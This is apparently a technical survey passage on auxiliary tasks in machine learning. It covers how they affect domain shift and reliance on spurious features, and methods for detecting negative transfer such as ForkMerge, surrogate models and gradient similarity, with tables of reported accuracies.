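In the cropland dataset, the model predicts whether a satellite image shows mostly cropland. The auxiliary information is the location and three vegetation-related bands. The source is Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the target is Indiana and Kentucky. In the land-cover dataset, the model classifies a time series of satellite measurements into six types, with climate data as the auxiliary information. The target is Africa and the source is the rest of the world.

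Each pair of figures gives source accuracy followed by target accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | CelebA | Cropland | Land cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.5% / 72.6% | 94.5% / 90.3% | 75.9% / 58.3% |
| Aux-input | 92.4% / 77.4% | 95.3% / 84.2% | 76.6% / 54.8% |
| Aux-output | 94.0% / 77.7% | 95.1% / 91.6% | 72.5% / 61.0% |
| In-N-Out | 93.4% / 79.4% | 95.5% / 91.9% | 77.4% / 61.5% |

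The aux-output model beat the baseline on all three targets. The aux-input model did well on CelebA, probably because attributes such as makeup mean much the same whether or not someone is wearing a hat. On both satellite datasets, its accuracy rose on the source and fell on the target. The size of the drop is uncertain, especially on cropland, where the 90% interval for the aux-input model's target accuracy extends 4.2 points either side of the average.

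In-N-Out scores only 0.3 and 0.5 points higher than the aux-output model on the satellite targets, which is within the error bars. Its clearest benefit is on the land-cover source domain, where it recovers the accuracy lost in pre-training. Another round of pseudolabelling, this time on unlabelled data from both domains, raised target accuracy to 80.4% on CelebA, 92.2% on cropland and 62.6% on land cover.

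Coordinates seem to have caused most of the harm on cropland. With only the vegetation bands as extra inputs, target accuracy was 1.5 points above the baseline. Coordinates from Indiana or Kentucky lie outside the training states, so the model has to extrapolate, much as it does with large values of z₂ in Example 1.

Predicting location as part of the auxiliary target did not cause the same damage, even though location separates the domains and so breaks the rule Sun and colleagues proposed for choosing self-supervised tasks. These networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions either, because the researchers fine-tuned the encoder along with the head.

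### Unlabelled data from the target domain

Xie and colleagues describe unlabelled target data as crucial for improving performance on the target. To test this, they pre-trained land-cover models on equal amounts of unlabelled data from different places. The baseline's target accuracy was 58.3%. Pre-training on source data alone gave no gain, at 57.7%, while target data alone gave 59.3% and a balanced mix gave 59.8%.

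The difference is about two points with overlapping error bars, and the same test on cropland found no significant difference, so "crucial" is a strong word. The direction still makes sense for neural networks. In the linear model, unlimited source data would be enough to find w. A neural network trained only on data from other continents may learn features that predict the climate there but not in Africa.

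### Later work

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tried a simpler way to combine the models that Xie and colleagues had trained. They adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy on source data, then averaged the predicted probabilities. Target accuracy was 91.3% on cropland (compared with 90.6% for In-N-Out's self-training), 60.8% on land cover (compared with 61.0%) and 77.6% on CelebA (compared with 78.7%). The averaging step needs no unlabelled data, although the aux-output model had already used some in pre-training. At test time, the ensemble needs z and has to run two models.

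Their theory predicts that averaging works less well when a spurious correlation reverses in the target domain. On Waterbirds, they combined a standard model with 60.4% worst-group accuracy and a more robust one with 88.1%, and the combined model's accuracy fell between the two.

*MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) is a larger test of auxiliary targets. The model learned to recognise animal species from sound recordings while also learning to predict the location, season and background species, without a separate pre-training stage. Most training recordings focused on one animal, while many of the tests used continuous recordings with overlapping sounds.

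On seven bird datasets, the extra targets raised average AUC from 0.891 to 0.906. The gain was 0.045 in Peru but averaged 0.006 across the North American and European datasets, which resemble more of the training data. On a worldwide collection, AUC rose by 0.018 with the better of two types of head, but fell by 0.024 on desert recordings. In a separate test on species left out of training, the extra targets helped when the models had few examples of each species. With more examples, the baseline did better on recordings like those in the training set.

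These results show that joint training on auxiliary targets can improve performance in new places, but other targets may not have the same effect. The researchers chose these three from nine kinds of metadata using validation tasks that resembled the final tests. For some other metadata, including time of day, training the encoder to remove the information worked better than training it to predict the information. The study didn't measure reliance on a spurious feature or test the same metadata as inputs.

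Other work suggests that geographic inputs can help if they describe conditions on the ground. *SatCLIP* (2023) warns that raw coordinates can worsen geographic shifts and proposes replacing them with features learned from satellite images of each place. In *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization* (2025), a layer of prior geographic information raised accuracy by 4.12% in two cities outside the training area. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) uses location to estimate which domain an image belongs to and reports better worst-group performance on four datasets.

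*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the two options in language-model training by placing information such as a document's web address or a quality score either before the text, as an input, or after it, as something to predict. To match the benchmark performance of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a model needed 60 billion with the best inputs and 80 billion with the best targets. A coarse quality score helped only as a target, while a web address helped much more as an input. These experiments measured training efficiency, so they don't show which option is safer when the data change.

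## Can an auxiliary task reduce reliance on spurious features?

An auxiliary task can reduce reliance on a spurious feature in at least two ways. It can lead an encoder with little capacity for both features to favour the core one, or it can help the model learn from the few training examples that contradict the spurious correlation. The first effect is large in a simulation by Kulkarni and colleagues but small and uncertain in their experiments on real data. Experiments with language models provide stronger support for the second.

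### One core feature and one spurious feature

The simulation uses the same kind of data as the one by Sagawa and colleagues in the first section, with one feature of each type. The label y and the spurious attribute s are each +1 or −1, and

x_core = y + normal noise with variance σ²_core

x_spur = s + normal noise with variance σ²_spur

Kulkarni and colleagues set the variances to 0.6 and 0.1, and made s equal to y in 900 of 1,000 training examples.

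Using x_spur helps a classifier on the training distribution. The signs of x_core and x_spur each match the label about 90% of the time. The best linear predictor under squared error uses both features, with weights of 0.41 on x_core and 0.43 on x_spur. It classifies about 94% of the training distribution correctly, but only 48% of the examples where s and y disagree.

The auxiliary task is to recover the original features after adding noise with variance 1 to each. Suppose the model estimates each feature separately, by multiplying its noisy value x̃ by a weight w. The expected squared error is lowest when w = E[x·x̃] / E[x̃²]. The added noise is independent of x and averages zero, so

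w = (σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σ²_noise)

where μ is the size of the feature's average for a given label or attribute value, here 1. The best weight is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62, for the core feature and 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, for the spurious one. The core feature's larger variance makes it a less reliable guide to the label, but it also means that there is more of it to reconstruct. So reconstruction favours the core feature in a case where the classifier slightly favours the spurious one.

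This preference depends on the scale of the features, not on which one is core. If the spurious feature were recorded in units that doubled its values, its mean would be 2, its variance would be 0.4, and its reconstruction weight would rise to 0.81. Reconstruction would then favour the spurious feature, even though it would be just as informative about the label as before.

### Why the shared layer has to be small

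A preference for the core feature doesn't help if the encoder can easily pass on both features, because the main head can then use the spurious one while the reconstruction head uses both. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore limited the shared layer, which multiplies the two features by a_core and a_spur. They fixed |a_core| + |a_spur| at either 0.1 or 10 and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Small shared layer (0.1) | Large shared layer (10) |
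|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Main task and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

With a total of 0.1, neither feature can get close to its ideal reconstruction weight, so the two compete. Increasing a feature's weight from zero initially lowers its squared error at a rate of 2(σ² + μ²), which is 3.2 for the core feature and 2.2 for the spurious one, so most of the limited weight goes to the core feature. The main head also has a penalty on large weights, and it incurs less of that penalty by using the feature that arrives at the larger scale. With a total of 10, the model can reach both ideal weights, so the features no longer compete.

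With the large layer, adding reconstruction lowered worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to zero, which means the classifier relied almost entirely on the spurious feature. The lack of competition explains why reconstruction didn't help, but not why the model did so much worse than the single-task one.

The 94.0% accuracy is also too high for the stated settings. With a core variance of 0.6, even the best possible classifier averages only about 90% over four equally common groups. If 0.6 were the standard deviation, the maximum would be about 95%, so 0.6 may be a standard deviation mislabelled as a variance. Reconstruction would favour the core feature in either case.

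Researchers already had some reason to suspect that spare capacity is a problem. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that enlarging a model well past the point where it fits the training data can raise its error on minority groups, even as its average error falls.

### Results on birds and online comments

For real data, Kulkarni and colleagues started from networks that others had already trained by reconstruction: a vision transformer for images and the language model BERT for text. They fine-tuned each one on the main task together with its original pre-training task, which was filling in hidden parts of pictures for the vision transformer and masked words for BERT. Both tasks used only the main task's training examples, so the comparison involved no extra data.

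In these networks, no single weight corresponds to a core or spurious feature. The researchers instead added a penalty on the absolute values of the features h entering the two heads:

L = L_main + α_aux · L_aux + α_reg · (‖h_main‖₁ + ‖h_aux‖₁)

The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage, with the standard deviation over five runs. The small CivilComments set is a 5% sample of the full one. Just Train Twice trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. "Labels" means the researchers used group labels on the validation set to choose the best checkpoint. Otherwise they chose it by average accuracy.

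| Training | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, labels | Small CivilComments, no labels | Small CivilComments, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 5.6 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.1 ± 1.2 | 85.9 ± 2.5 | 52.5 ± 5.2 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| ERM with penalty | 82.0 ± 5.4 | 86.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 4.0 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| ERM with reconstruction | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.3 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 6.6 | 68.5 ± 0.4 |
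| ERM with both | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 53.7 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |

Without group labels, plain multi-task training made no difference on Waterbirds and gained 6.7 points on the comments. Multi-task training with the penalty beat ERM in all four comparisons, and the paper recommends it for that consistency. But on the comments without group labels, it scored 4.6 points lower than plain multi-task training, so the penalty seems to have removed most of the gain.

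All the gains without group labels are uncertain. With five runs each, the 3.2-point gain on Waterbirds has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the 6.7-point gain on the comments has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The pattern across columns is more encouraging than any single result, but the method was tuned in the same study that proposed it.

The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the auxiliary task. Using group labels to choose it raised plain ERM's score by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 15.8 on the comments. Consistent with this, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on familiar data. A developer who selects for average performance may therefore also select for the spurious feature.

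On the full datasets, with group labels used to choose checkpoints, the penalised version raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 85.4% to 87.5% on Waterbirds, from 67.6% to 69.7% on MultiNLI and from 61.3% to 68.2% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which needs group labels for every training example, reached 93.9%, 78.0% and 69.9%. The auxiliary task closed about a quarter of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, a fifth on MultiNLI and four-fifths on CivilComments. The ERM and group DRO figures for the two text datasets come from another paper, which makes those comparisons less reliable.

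### When the benefit disappeared

The method failed on Waterbirds when Kulkarni and colleagues trained from random weights instead of a pre-trained model. When they chose checkpoints by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 4.5% for ERM, 10.8% for Just Train Twice and 1.7% for the penalised multi-task version. When they used group labels to choose checkpoints, Just Train Twice reached 49.9% and the multi-task version reached 12.0%. The researchers suggest that 4,795 examples are too few for a network to learn to fill in images well, and an auxiliary task that the network can't solve does little to shape its features.

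The choice of auxiliary task also mattered. On Waterbirds, a contrastive task did about as well as reconstruction (84.0% without group labels). On the comments, replacing masked-word prediction with next-word prediction lowered worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 50.9%, slightly below ERM. BERT reads text in both directions, which the researchers think makes it a poor fit for next-word prediction. They recommend using the task the model was pre-trained on.

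In an earlier workshop paper, *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues ran the masked-word task on new, unlabelled comments instead of the same number of training comments. This raised worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 57.2% without group labels, and from 69.4% to 70.5% with them. The weakest penalty they tried, with a weight of about 0.37, worked best on both datasets. Weights above 1 caused a large drop in performance, presumably because too strong a penalty removes core features as well as spurious ones.

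### Learning from rare counterexamples

Auxiliary tasks with human labels can also help, as Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They studied word overlap, a spurious feature in two language tasks. In MultiNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), two questions containing the same words usually mean the same thing.

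These links don't hold in two challenge datasets. HANS contains pairs such as "The lawyer who paid the doctor slept" and "The doctor slept", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow from it. PAWS contains pairs such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa either on the main dataset alone or on the main dataset together with several auxiliary datasets. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Each dataset had its own linear head on the shared encoder. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

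| Model | Main dataset → challenge test | Main dataset only | With auxiliary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MultiNLI → HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| BERT | QQP → PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI → HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| RoBERTa | QQP → PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

The gains on PAWS are large compared with the spread between runs, which is about 1 to 2 points, although BERT still did worse than random guessing would on a yes-or-no question. On a second version of PAWS built from Wikipedia sentences, BERT gained 5.1 points and RoBERTa gained 8.1. For BERT on HANS, the paper reports the spread of the single-task score as 3.4 points in one place and 0.2 in another. Even with the larger figure, the gain is more than three times its standard error. RoBERTa gained nothing on HANS, perhaps because it could already learn enough from MultiNLI.

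Accuracy on ordinary test examples barely changed. It fell by 0.8 to 1.0 points on MultiNLI and rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on QQP.

To find out which auxiliary datasets helped, Tu and colleagues removed them from BERT's training one at a time.

| Main dataset → challenge test | Auxiliary dataset removed | Examples in it | Change in challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI → HANS | QQP | 364,000 | −5.0 points |
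| MultiNLI → HANS | PAWS | 60,000 | −3.6 points |
| MultiNLI → HANS | SNLI | 549,000 | −1.3 points |
| QQP → PAWS | MultiNLI | 393,000 | −3.6 points |
| QQP → PAWS | SNLI | 549,000 | −1.7 points |
| QQP → PAWS | HANS | 30,000 | −0.6 points |

SNLI, an older dataset for the same task as MultiNLI, helped MultiNLI less than QQP did. HANS, which other researchers built to break the word-overlap link, was the least useful addition to QQP. The spreads are as large as 3.7 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the auxiliary data evidently didn't need many counterexamples to be useful.

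The counterexamples in the main dataset, QQP, mattered far more than those in the auxiliary dataset, MultiNLI. QQP has only a few hundred pairs of questions with exactly the same words but different meanings. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them, about 0.06% of the dataset, BERT's multi-task accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI had about the same effect as removing 727 random examples.

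The multi-task model scored 38.2%, only 2.1 points higher than the single-task model. But the single-task model had trained on the 228 counterexamples, so this comparison may understate how much the auxiliary datasets still helped without those examples.

The detailed HANS results support the same explanation. BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on one of three types of sentence pair, but by no more than 3 points on the other two. The type with the large gain makes up 85% of the HANS-like counterexamples in MultiNLI. The auxiliary datasets seem to have helped BERT learn a rare pattern from fewer examples, without helping much on patterns that MultiNLI hardly contains.

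In these experiments, the benefit of training on both MultiNLI and QQP to the core features evidently outweighed any added reliance on word overlap. Hu and colleagues' argument might suggest the opposite result, since word overlap is a misleading clue in both datasets, and training on both could have made the model rely on it more.

### Why reconstruction helps in some studies and hurts in others

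Reconstruction improved worst-group accuracy in the simulation, but Sun and colleagues advised against it for domain adaptation. Both make sense if reconstruction favours whatever varies most in the input. It should then help when the spurious feature varies little, and hurt when an irrelevant difference, such as brightness, varies a lot. This explanation is inferred from several studies, none of which tests it directly.

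In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) analyse a linear encoder trained jointly to predict labels and reconstruct inputs. With no weight on reconstruction, the model is ordinary least-squares regression. As that weight grows, the encoder approaches principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most.

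The Gaussian model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the encoder can pass only one number to the main head and, as before, s agrees with y in 90% of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two extremes, an encoder trained only on the main labels and one trained only to reconstruct the inputs.

| Variance of the noise in each feature | Encoder trained on labels | Encoder trained to reconstruct |
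|---|---|---|
| Core 0.6, spurious 0.1 | 48% | 63% |
| Core 0.1, spurious 0.6 | 99.8% | 37% |

In the first row, reconstruction gives more weight to the core feature and helps the worst group. In the second, the labels alone would have produced an excellent classifier, but reconstruction ruins it by giving more weight to the spurious feature. Adding equal Gaussian noise to both inputs in the reconstruction task does not change these figures. Balestriero and LeCun prove that such noise does not affect the main task in the linear model, although hiding parts of the input can.

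They also tested how useful the most variable parts of real images are for classification. A network reached 45% accuracy when trained on small photographs reduced to the directions that explain 90% of pixel variance. It reached 55% when trained on only the least variable directions, which explain about 20% of the variance. Reconstruction and classification needed similar features when images had no background, but less similar ones when a background was present.

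The brightness gap between day and dusk photographs is an extreme case of a variable but irrelevant feature, because it affects almost every pixel. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, derive a condition for when a linear encoder drops irrelevant features of this kind. In the simplest case, training adds random variation that resembles the irrelevant feature but is α times as large. With unlimited data, reconstruction drops the feature only if

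α² > v_irrelevant / v_useful − 1

where v_irrelevant is the largest variance of any irrelevant feature and v_useful is the smallest variance of any useful one. If the irrelevant feature varies less than every useful one, the encoder drops it without help. If its variance is five times that of the weakest useful feature, α must exceed 2. More data can't make up for a smaller α, whereas a model trained on labels can learn to ignore the irrelevant feature from enough examples.

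Contrastive learning and related methods, which compare features instead of pixels, require less than reconstruction does when irrelevant features vary a lot. In experiments on photographs with increasingly severe corruptions, a reconstruction model's accuracy fell by 25% on average, while the accuracy of two models that compare features fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. One of those two had a different architecture, which may account for part of the difference.

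This also fits the earlier observation that reconstruction can work when it uses only the target domain or a single test image, because the day–dusk difference adds no variance to that data.

The explanation is less convincing for the real datasets that Kulkarni and colleagues used. In Waterbirds, the background fills much of the image and probably varies more than the bird, so reconstruction should favour the background. Plain reconstruction indeed gave no benefit there, but the penalised version did slightly better than ERM, although the theory would predict harm. For text, it isn't obvious how to compare the variance of a mention of religion with that of a toxic remark. Van Assel and colleagues analyse irrelevant features that are independent of the useful ones, so their condition applies more directly to brightness than to a background that predicts the label.

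A direct test would change how much the spurious feature varies without changing how well it predicts the label. Researchers could make several versions of Waterbirds with the same birds and 95/5 split but increasing background contrast. They would train the same limited encoder on each version with and without reconstruction, then swap the backgrounds and count how many predictions change. Higher contrast may make the background easier to use even without reconstruction, so they would compare the two models at each contrast level. If the explanation is right, reconstruction should reduce reliance on the background at low contrast and increase it at high contrast.

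For domain adaptation, researchers could widen the brightness gap between source and target in steps, and run the reconstruction task either on both domains or on the target alone. As the gap widens, target accuracy should fall relative to a model without reconstruction, but only when reconstruction uses both domains.

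## Can a harmful auxiliary task be detected before deployment?

A developer can detect a harmful auxiliary task by training the model with and without it, then comparing the two versions on labelled data from the target domain. This takes a lot of compute when there are many candidate tasks. Several methods reduce the compute required, but they all still need labelled data that resemble the target.

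### The negative transfer gap

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define a negative transfer gap for extra training data. Applied to an auxiliary task, their definition becomes

gap = R(A(main + auxiliary)) − R(A(main))

Here A is the training algorithm and R is the trained model's expected error on the main task in the target domain. A positive gap means the auxiliary task did harm.

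Both terms in the gap have to use the same algorithm. If we instead compared the best possible algorithm with the extra task to the best possible one without it, the gap could never be positive, because the first algorithm could ignore the task. Harm therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, so a developer who changes the network has to measure the gap again.

*ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference in performance instead of error and calls it the transfer gain, so a negative number means harm. The figures below follow that convention.

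### What the gap depends on

Wang and colleagues measured how much a model gained from labelled source data, compared with using target data alone. In one experiment, the source data were Amazon product photographs and the target data were SLR photographs of the same 31 kinds of object. To push the domains apart, they added noise to a share of the source images and assigned random labels to an equal share, chosen independently. The table shows the change in target accuracy, in percentage points, for a method that uses a discriminator to align the domains.

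| Share of source data corrupted | No target labels | 10% of target labelled | 30% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +73.7 | +28.4 | +1.5 | −4.6 |
| 30% | +37.3 | +4.4 | −6.5 | −12.1 |
| 70% | +17.2 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −18.8 |
| 90% | +9.7 | −18.4 | −28.4 | −23.2 |

The source data did more harm as the corruption increased. They also became less useful as the number of target labels grew, because the model trained without source data improved.

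The first column shows how misleading a weak baseline can be. Without source data or target labels, the baseline could only guess, so even 12.9% accuracy counted as a success. An auxiliary task is usually compared with a stronger baseline, a model that already has labelled source data for the main task, so adding the auxiliary task can do harm even when there are no target labels.

Whether the source data helped also depended on the algorithm. In transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, with 70% corruption and at most three labelled target images per class, the source data raised accuracy by 6.8 points for one method and lowered it by 12.2 points for another.

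Noise in the images alone did no harm. In a test with two very similar domains, the researchers added noise to every source image but kept the correct labels, and three methods still gained 6.2 to 8.0 points. This fits the earlier distinction between a shift in the inputs and a shift in how the inputs relate to the labels. However, random labels only weaken that relationship, whereas a spurious correlation adds a misleading one, so these experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a spurious feature.

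### How the auxiliary weight changes the training data

Jiang and colleagues studied DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in six styles, including paintings, sketches and photographs. The main task was to recognise 345 kinds of object in one style, and the auxiliary tasks were to recognise the same kinds of object in other styles.

The auxiliary weight λ can be treated as a choice of training distribution, because minimising L_main + λ · L_aux is like drawing a share λ/(1 + λ) of the training examples from the auxiliary data. This share is a fifth at λ = 0.25 and half at λ = 1.

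For paintings, a small weight improved accuracy and a large one reduced it. The researchers call this weak negative transfer, because a better choice of weight avoids it. For Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles from an online game, the other styles reduced accuracy at every weight. The researchers call this strong negative transfer, which can be avoided only by leaving out the auxiliary task.

To explain the difference, they measured each model's uncertainty on test images, defined as one minus its average confidence in its chosen answer. As λ increased, uncertainty on paintings fell and then rose, while the transfer gain rose and then fell. On Quickdraw, uncertainty rose steadily. They conclude that an auxiliary task is likely to hurt if it moves the training distribution further from the test distribution.

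The confidence measure can check for harm in a new domain without labels, but it can miss a spurious feature completely. In the earlier example, where the birds' usual backgrounds reverse in the target domain, a classifier that uses only the background would score higher on this measure than one that uses only the bird. The background classifier would be 90% confident in both domains, although its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The bird classifier would be 84% confident on average and 84% accurate in both.

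### Branching, validating and merging

The ForkMerge method adjusts λ during training:

1. Copy the current model into two branches.
2. Train one branch on the main task alone and the other on the main and auxiliary tasks together, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Average the two sets of parameters with weights 1 − λ and λ, trying several values of λ from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the average that does best on main-task validation data, and start again from there.

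For a single gradient step, averaging the branches is exactly the same as training with auxiliary weight λ:

(1 − λ)(θ − η·g_main) + λ(θ − η(g_main + g_aux)) = θ − η(g_main + λ·g_aux)

Here η is the step size and each g is the gradient of one task's loss. Over thousands of steps, averaging the models is no longer identical to mixing the data, but the averaged models still behaved much like models trained on the mixed data. If the auxiliary task only hurts, the search can set λ = 0 and discard that branch.

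The table gives accuracy on DomainNet for a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. With equal weights, the auxiliary losses count as much as the main one.

| Training | ResNet, average of six styles | ResNet, Quickdraw | Transformer, average of six styles | Transformer, Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 69.8% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 72.1% |
| All tasks, equal weights | 63.0% | 50.8% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
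| All tasks, then fine-tuning on the main task | 70.4% | 73.0% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| ForkMerge | 71.1% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

With the ResNet, ForkMerge gave an average relative gain of 2.0% over training on the main task alone, while equal weighting gave a loss of 9.6%. With the styles paired one at a time, equal weighting hurt in 23 of 30 cases and ForkMerge in none. Fine-tuning after joint training gave about half of ForkMerge's gain without branching.

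Equal weighting hurt the ResNet but helped the transformer on average, even though the images and tasks were the same. The researchers suggest that the larger transformer overfitted when it had only one style to learn from. A list of harmful tasks compiled with one network may therefore be wrong for another.

Tuning fixed task weights can achieve much of ForkMerge's benefit. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and two self-supervised tasks, the error was 20.3% with the main task alone, 15.7% with equal weights, 13.8% with the best fixed weights and 13.1% with ForkMerge.

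DomainNet has no separate validation set, so ForkMerge used half of each style's test images for validation, which gave it between 7,300 and 26,000 labelled examples per style. It therefore chose λ on data from the same distribution it was tested on. Few developers facing a new domain have this much labelled data from it.

### Predicting the effect of many tasks

Fifty candidate tasks can be combined in about a quadrillion ways, far too many to train a model on each. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) trains on a few hundred random combinations and uses a simple formula, the surrogate model, to predict how the rest would perform.

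For each random subset S of auxiliary tasks, they train a model on S and the main task and record its main-task validation loss, f(S). They then fit one score θ_i per task so that the sum of the scores in each subset is as close as possible to f(S). If the loss is 0.3 with tasks A and B, 0.4 with A and C, and 0.5 with B and C, the scores are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so A is the most useful. Finally, they train a model on the main task and every auxiliary task whose score is below a threshold, which they choose by validation.

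They tested this on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each state was a separate task, so a target state had 50 possible auxiliary tasks. After training on 400 random subsets of five states, they predicted whether new subsets would help or hurt. Over four target states, the average F1 score was 0.82, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

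A few bad tasks can cause much of the harm. On a text dataset with 164 auxiliary tasks, each based on labels from a different automatic rule, the method dropped only four. Accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 89.0% when training used all 164.

They also measured worst-group accuracy in six target states, dividing the people in each state into nine racial groups. The averages below come from their results for each state.

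| Training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target state only, group DRO | 75.1% |
| Target state only, Correct-n-Contrast | 75.2% |
| All states together | 74.8% |
| Best combination of one or two other states | 75.6% |
| States chosen with the surrogate model | 76.5% |

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, and Correct-n-Contrast is a contrastive method for the same purpose. The paper's main result is a gain of 1.17 points over whichever of the two did better in each state. The selected model was also trained on more data than either, but extra data alone can't explain the gain, because training on all the states did slightly worse than both methods.

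The 1.17-point gain is small given the size of the groups. In five of the six states, the smallest group has only 52 to 75 people. If the model does worst on that group, the gain is less than one extra correct prediction. The test data also come from the target state, so the experiment shows that task selection can help a rare group in a familiar population, but not that it can detect harm in a new one.

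Training hundreds of models is slow. On one text dataset, the procedure took 38 hours, compared with 2 hours for training once on everything. Training each trial model on 40% of the data for 20% of the usual time cut the total to 3 hours and barely changed the result.

### Newer selection methods

Recent work has mostly reduced the computation this kind of search needs. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, a 2025 paper on task grouping, uses gradients from the original model to estimate how that model would perform after fine-tuning on any subset of datasets. The estimates take seconds on an ordinary processor.

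*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) also avoids repeated training, and replaces the sum of scores with a formula that allows for interactions between tasks. The paper compares each method's estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining, which removes one task at a time and measures the change in loss. The new method's estimates had a 25% higher correlation with the retraining results than earlier methods' estimates did.

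However, leave-one-out retraining can also miss harmful tasks. Suppose two auxiliary tasks both teach the encoder to detect pasture. If only one is removed, the encoder still learns to detect pasture from the other, so each task looks harmless, even if removing both would make the model more accurate in a new domain.

*BandiK* (2025) treats the choice of auxiliary tasks as a bandit problem, in which each trial trains and tests a model with a candidate set of tasks on a random split of the data. It also warns that comparing many sets reduces statistical power. If a developer tested 50 useless tasks at the 5% significance level, on average two or three would look significant by chance.

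### Gradient similarity as a cheaper signal

Comparing the tasks' gradients takes less compute than training a model for every combination of tasks. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The evidence that cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients predicts harm is mixed. Jiang and colleagues took single training steps from the same partly trained model and found no strong correlation between this similarity and the change in validation performance. Some of the worst harm occurred when the gradients were closely aligned.

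By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of training two tasks together. The tasks were to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Keeping only pairs whose gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 avoided 77% of the harmful pairs and retained 85% of the useful ones.

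According to one study, gradients are informative only if the tasks share enough training examples. When the overlap was reduced in steps on a dataset of drug side effects, gradient similarity was a good guide to how the tasks were related above 40% overlap, but a poor one below 30%. This could explain the disagreement, since the DomainNet tasks share no images. But the threshold comes mainly from one dataset, in a preprint, and may not apply to other kinds of data.

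Zhang and Cheng use the correlation between two tasks' labels to measure whether the tasks are truly related. Gradient similarity tracked this measure well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.94 across seven datasets. But tracking label correlation is a weakness for detecting spurious features, because spuriously related labels such as "cow" and "pasture" are also strongly correlated in the training data.

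Two tasks that share a spurious feature can have closely aligned gradients. Suppose the main task is to recognise cows and the auxiliary task is to recognise tractors. Each label matches the presence of pasture in 90% of training photographs, and the two labels are otherwise unrelated. The model has one feature for cows, one for tractors and one for pasture, each with an average of +1 or −1 depending on whether the object or background is present. For linear predictors that start at zero and use squared loss, the directions of the first training step are

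cow task: (1, 0.64, 0.8)

tractor task: (0.64, 1, 0.8)

The cosine is 0.94, which suggests the tasks will help each other. Suppose, however, that in the target domain the cow label matches pasture only 10% of the time, while tractors still appear mostly in pastures. The best first step for recognising cows there is (1, −0.64, −0.8), and its cosine with the tractor task's training step is −0.31. A small step on the auxiliary task would therefore increase the main loss in the target domain. The developer would need labelled target photographs to detect this.

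Current methods often use only training data. *ChemOPD* (2026) groups chemistry tasks by the cosine between gradients from two separate samples of the training set. Using separate samples reduces the risk of chance agreement, but it doesn't rule out a spurious correlation that holds throughout the training data.

### Why the validation data matter most

All these methods can choose the wrong task if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. In the earlier cow example, the model that used the background did better on familiar photographs than the one that ignored it, but about six points worse once the link between cows and pastures disappeared. Selecting for validation accuracy on familiar data would favor the model that used the background.

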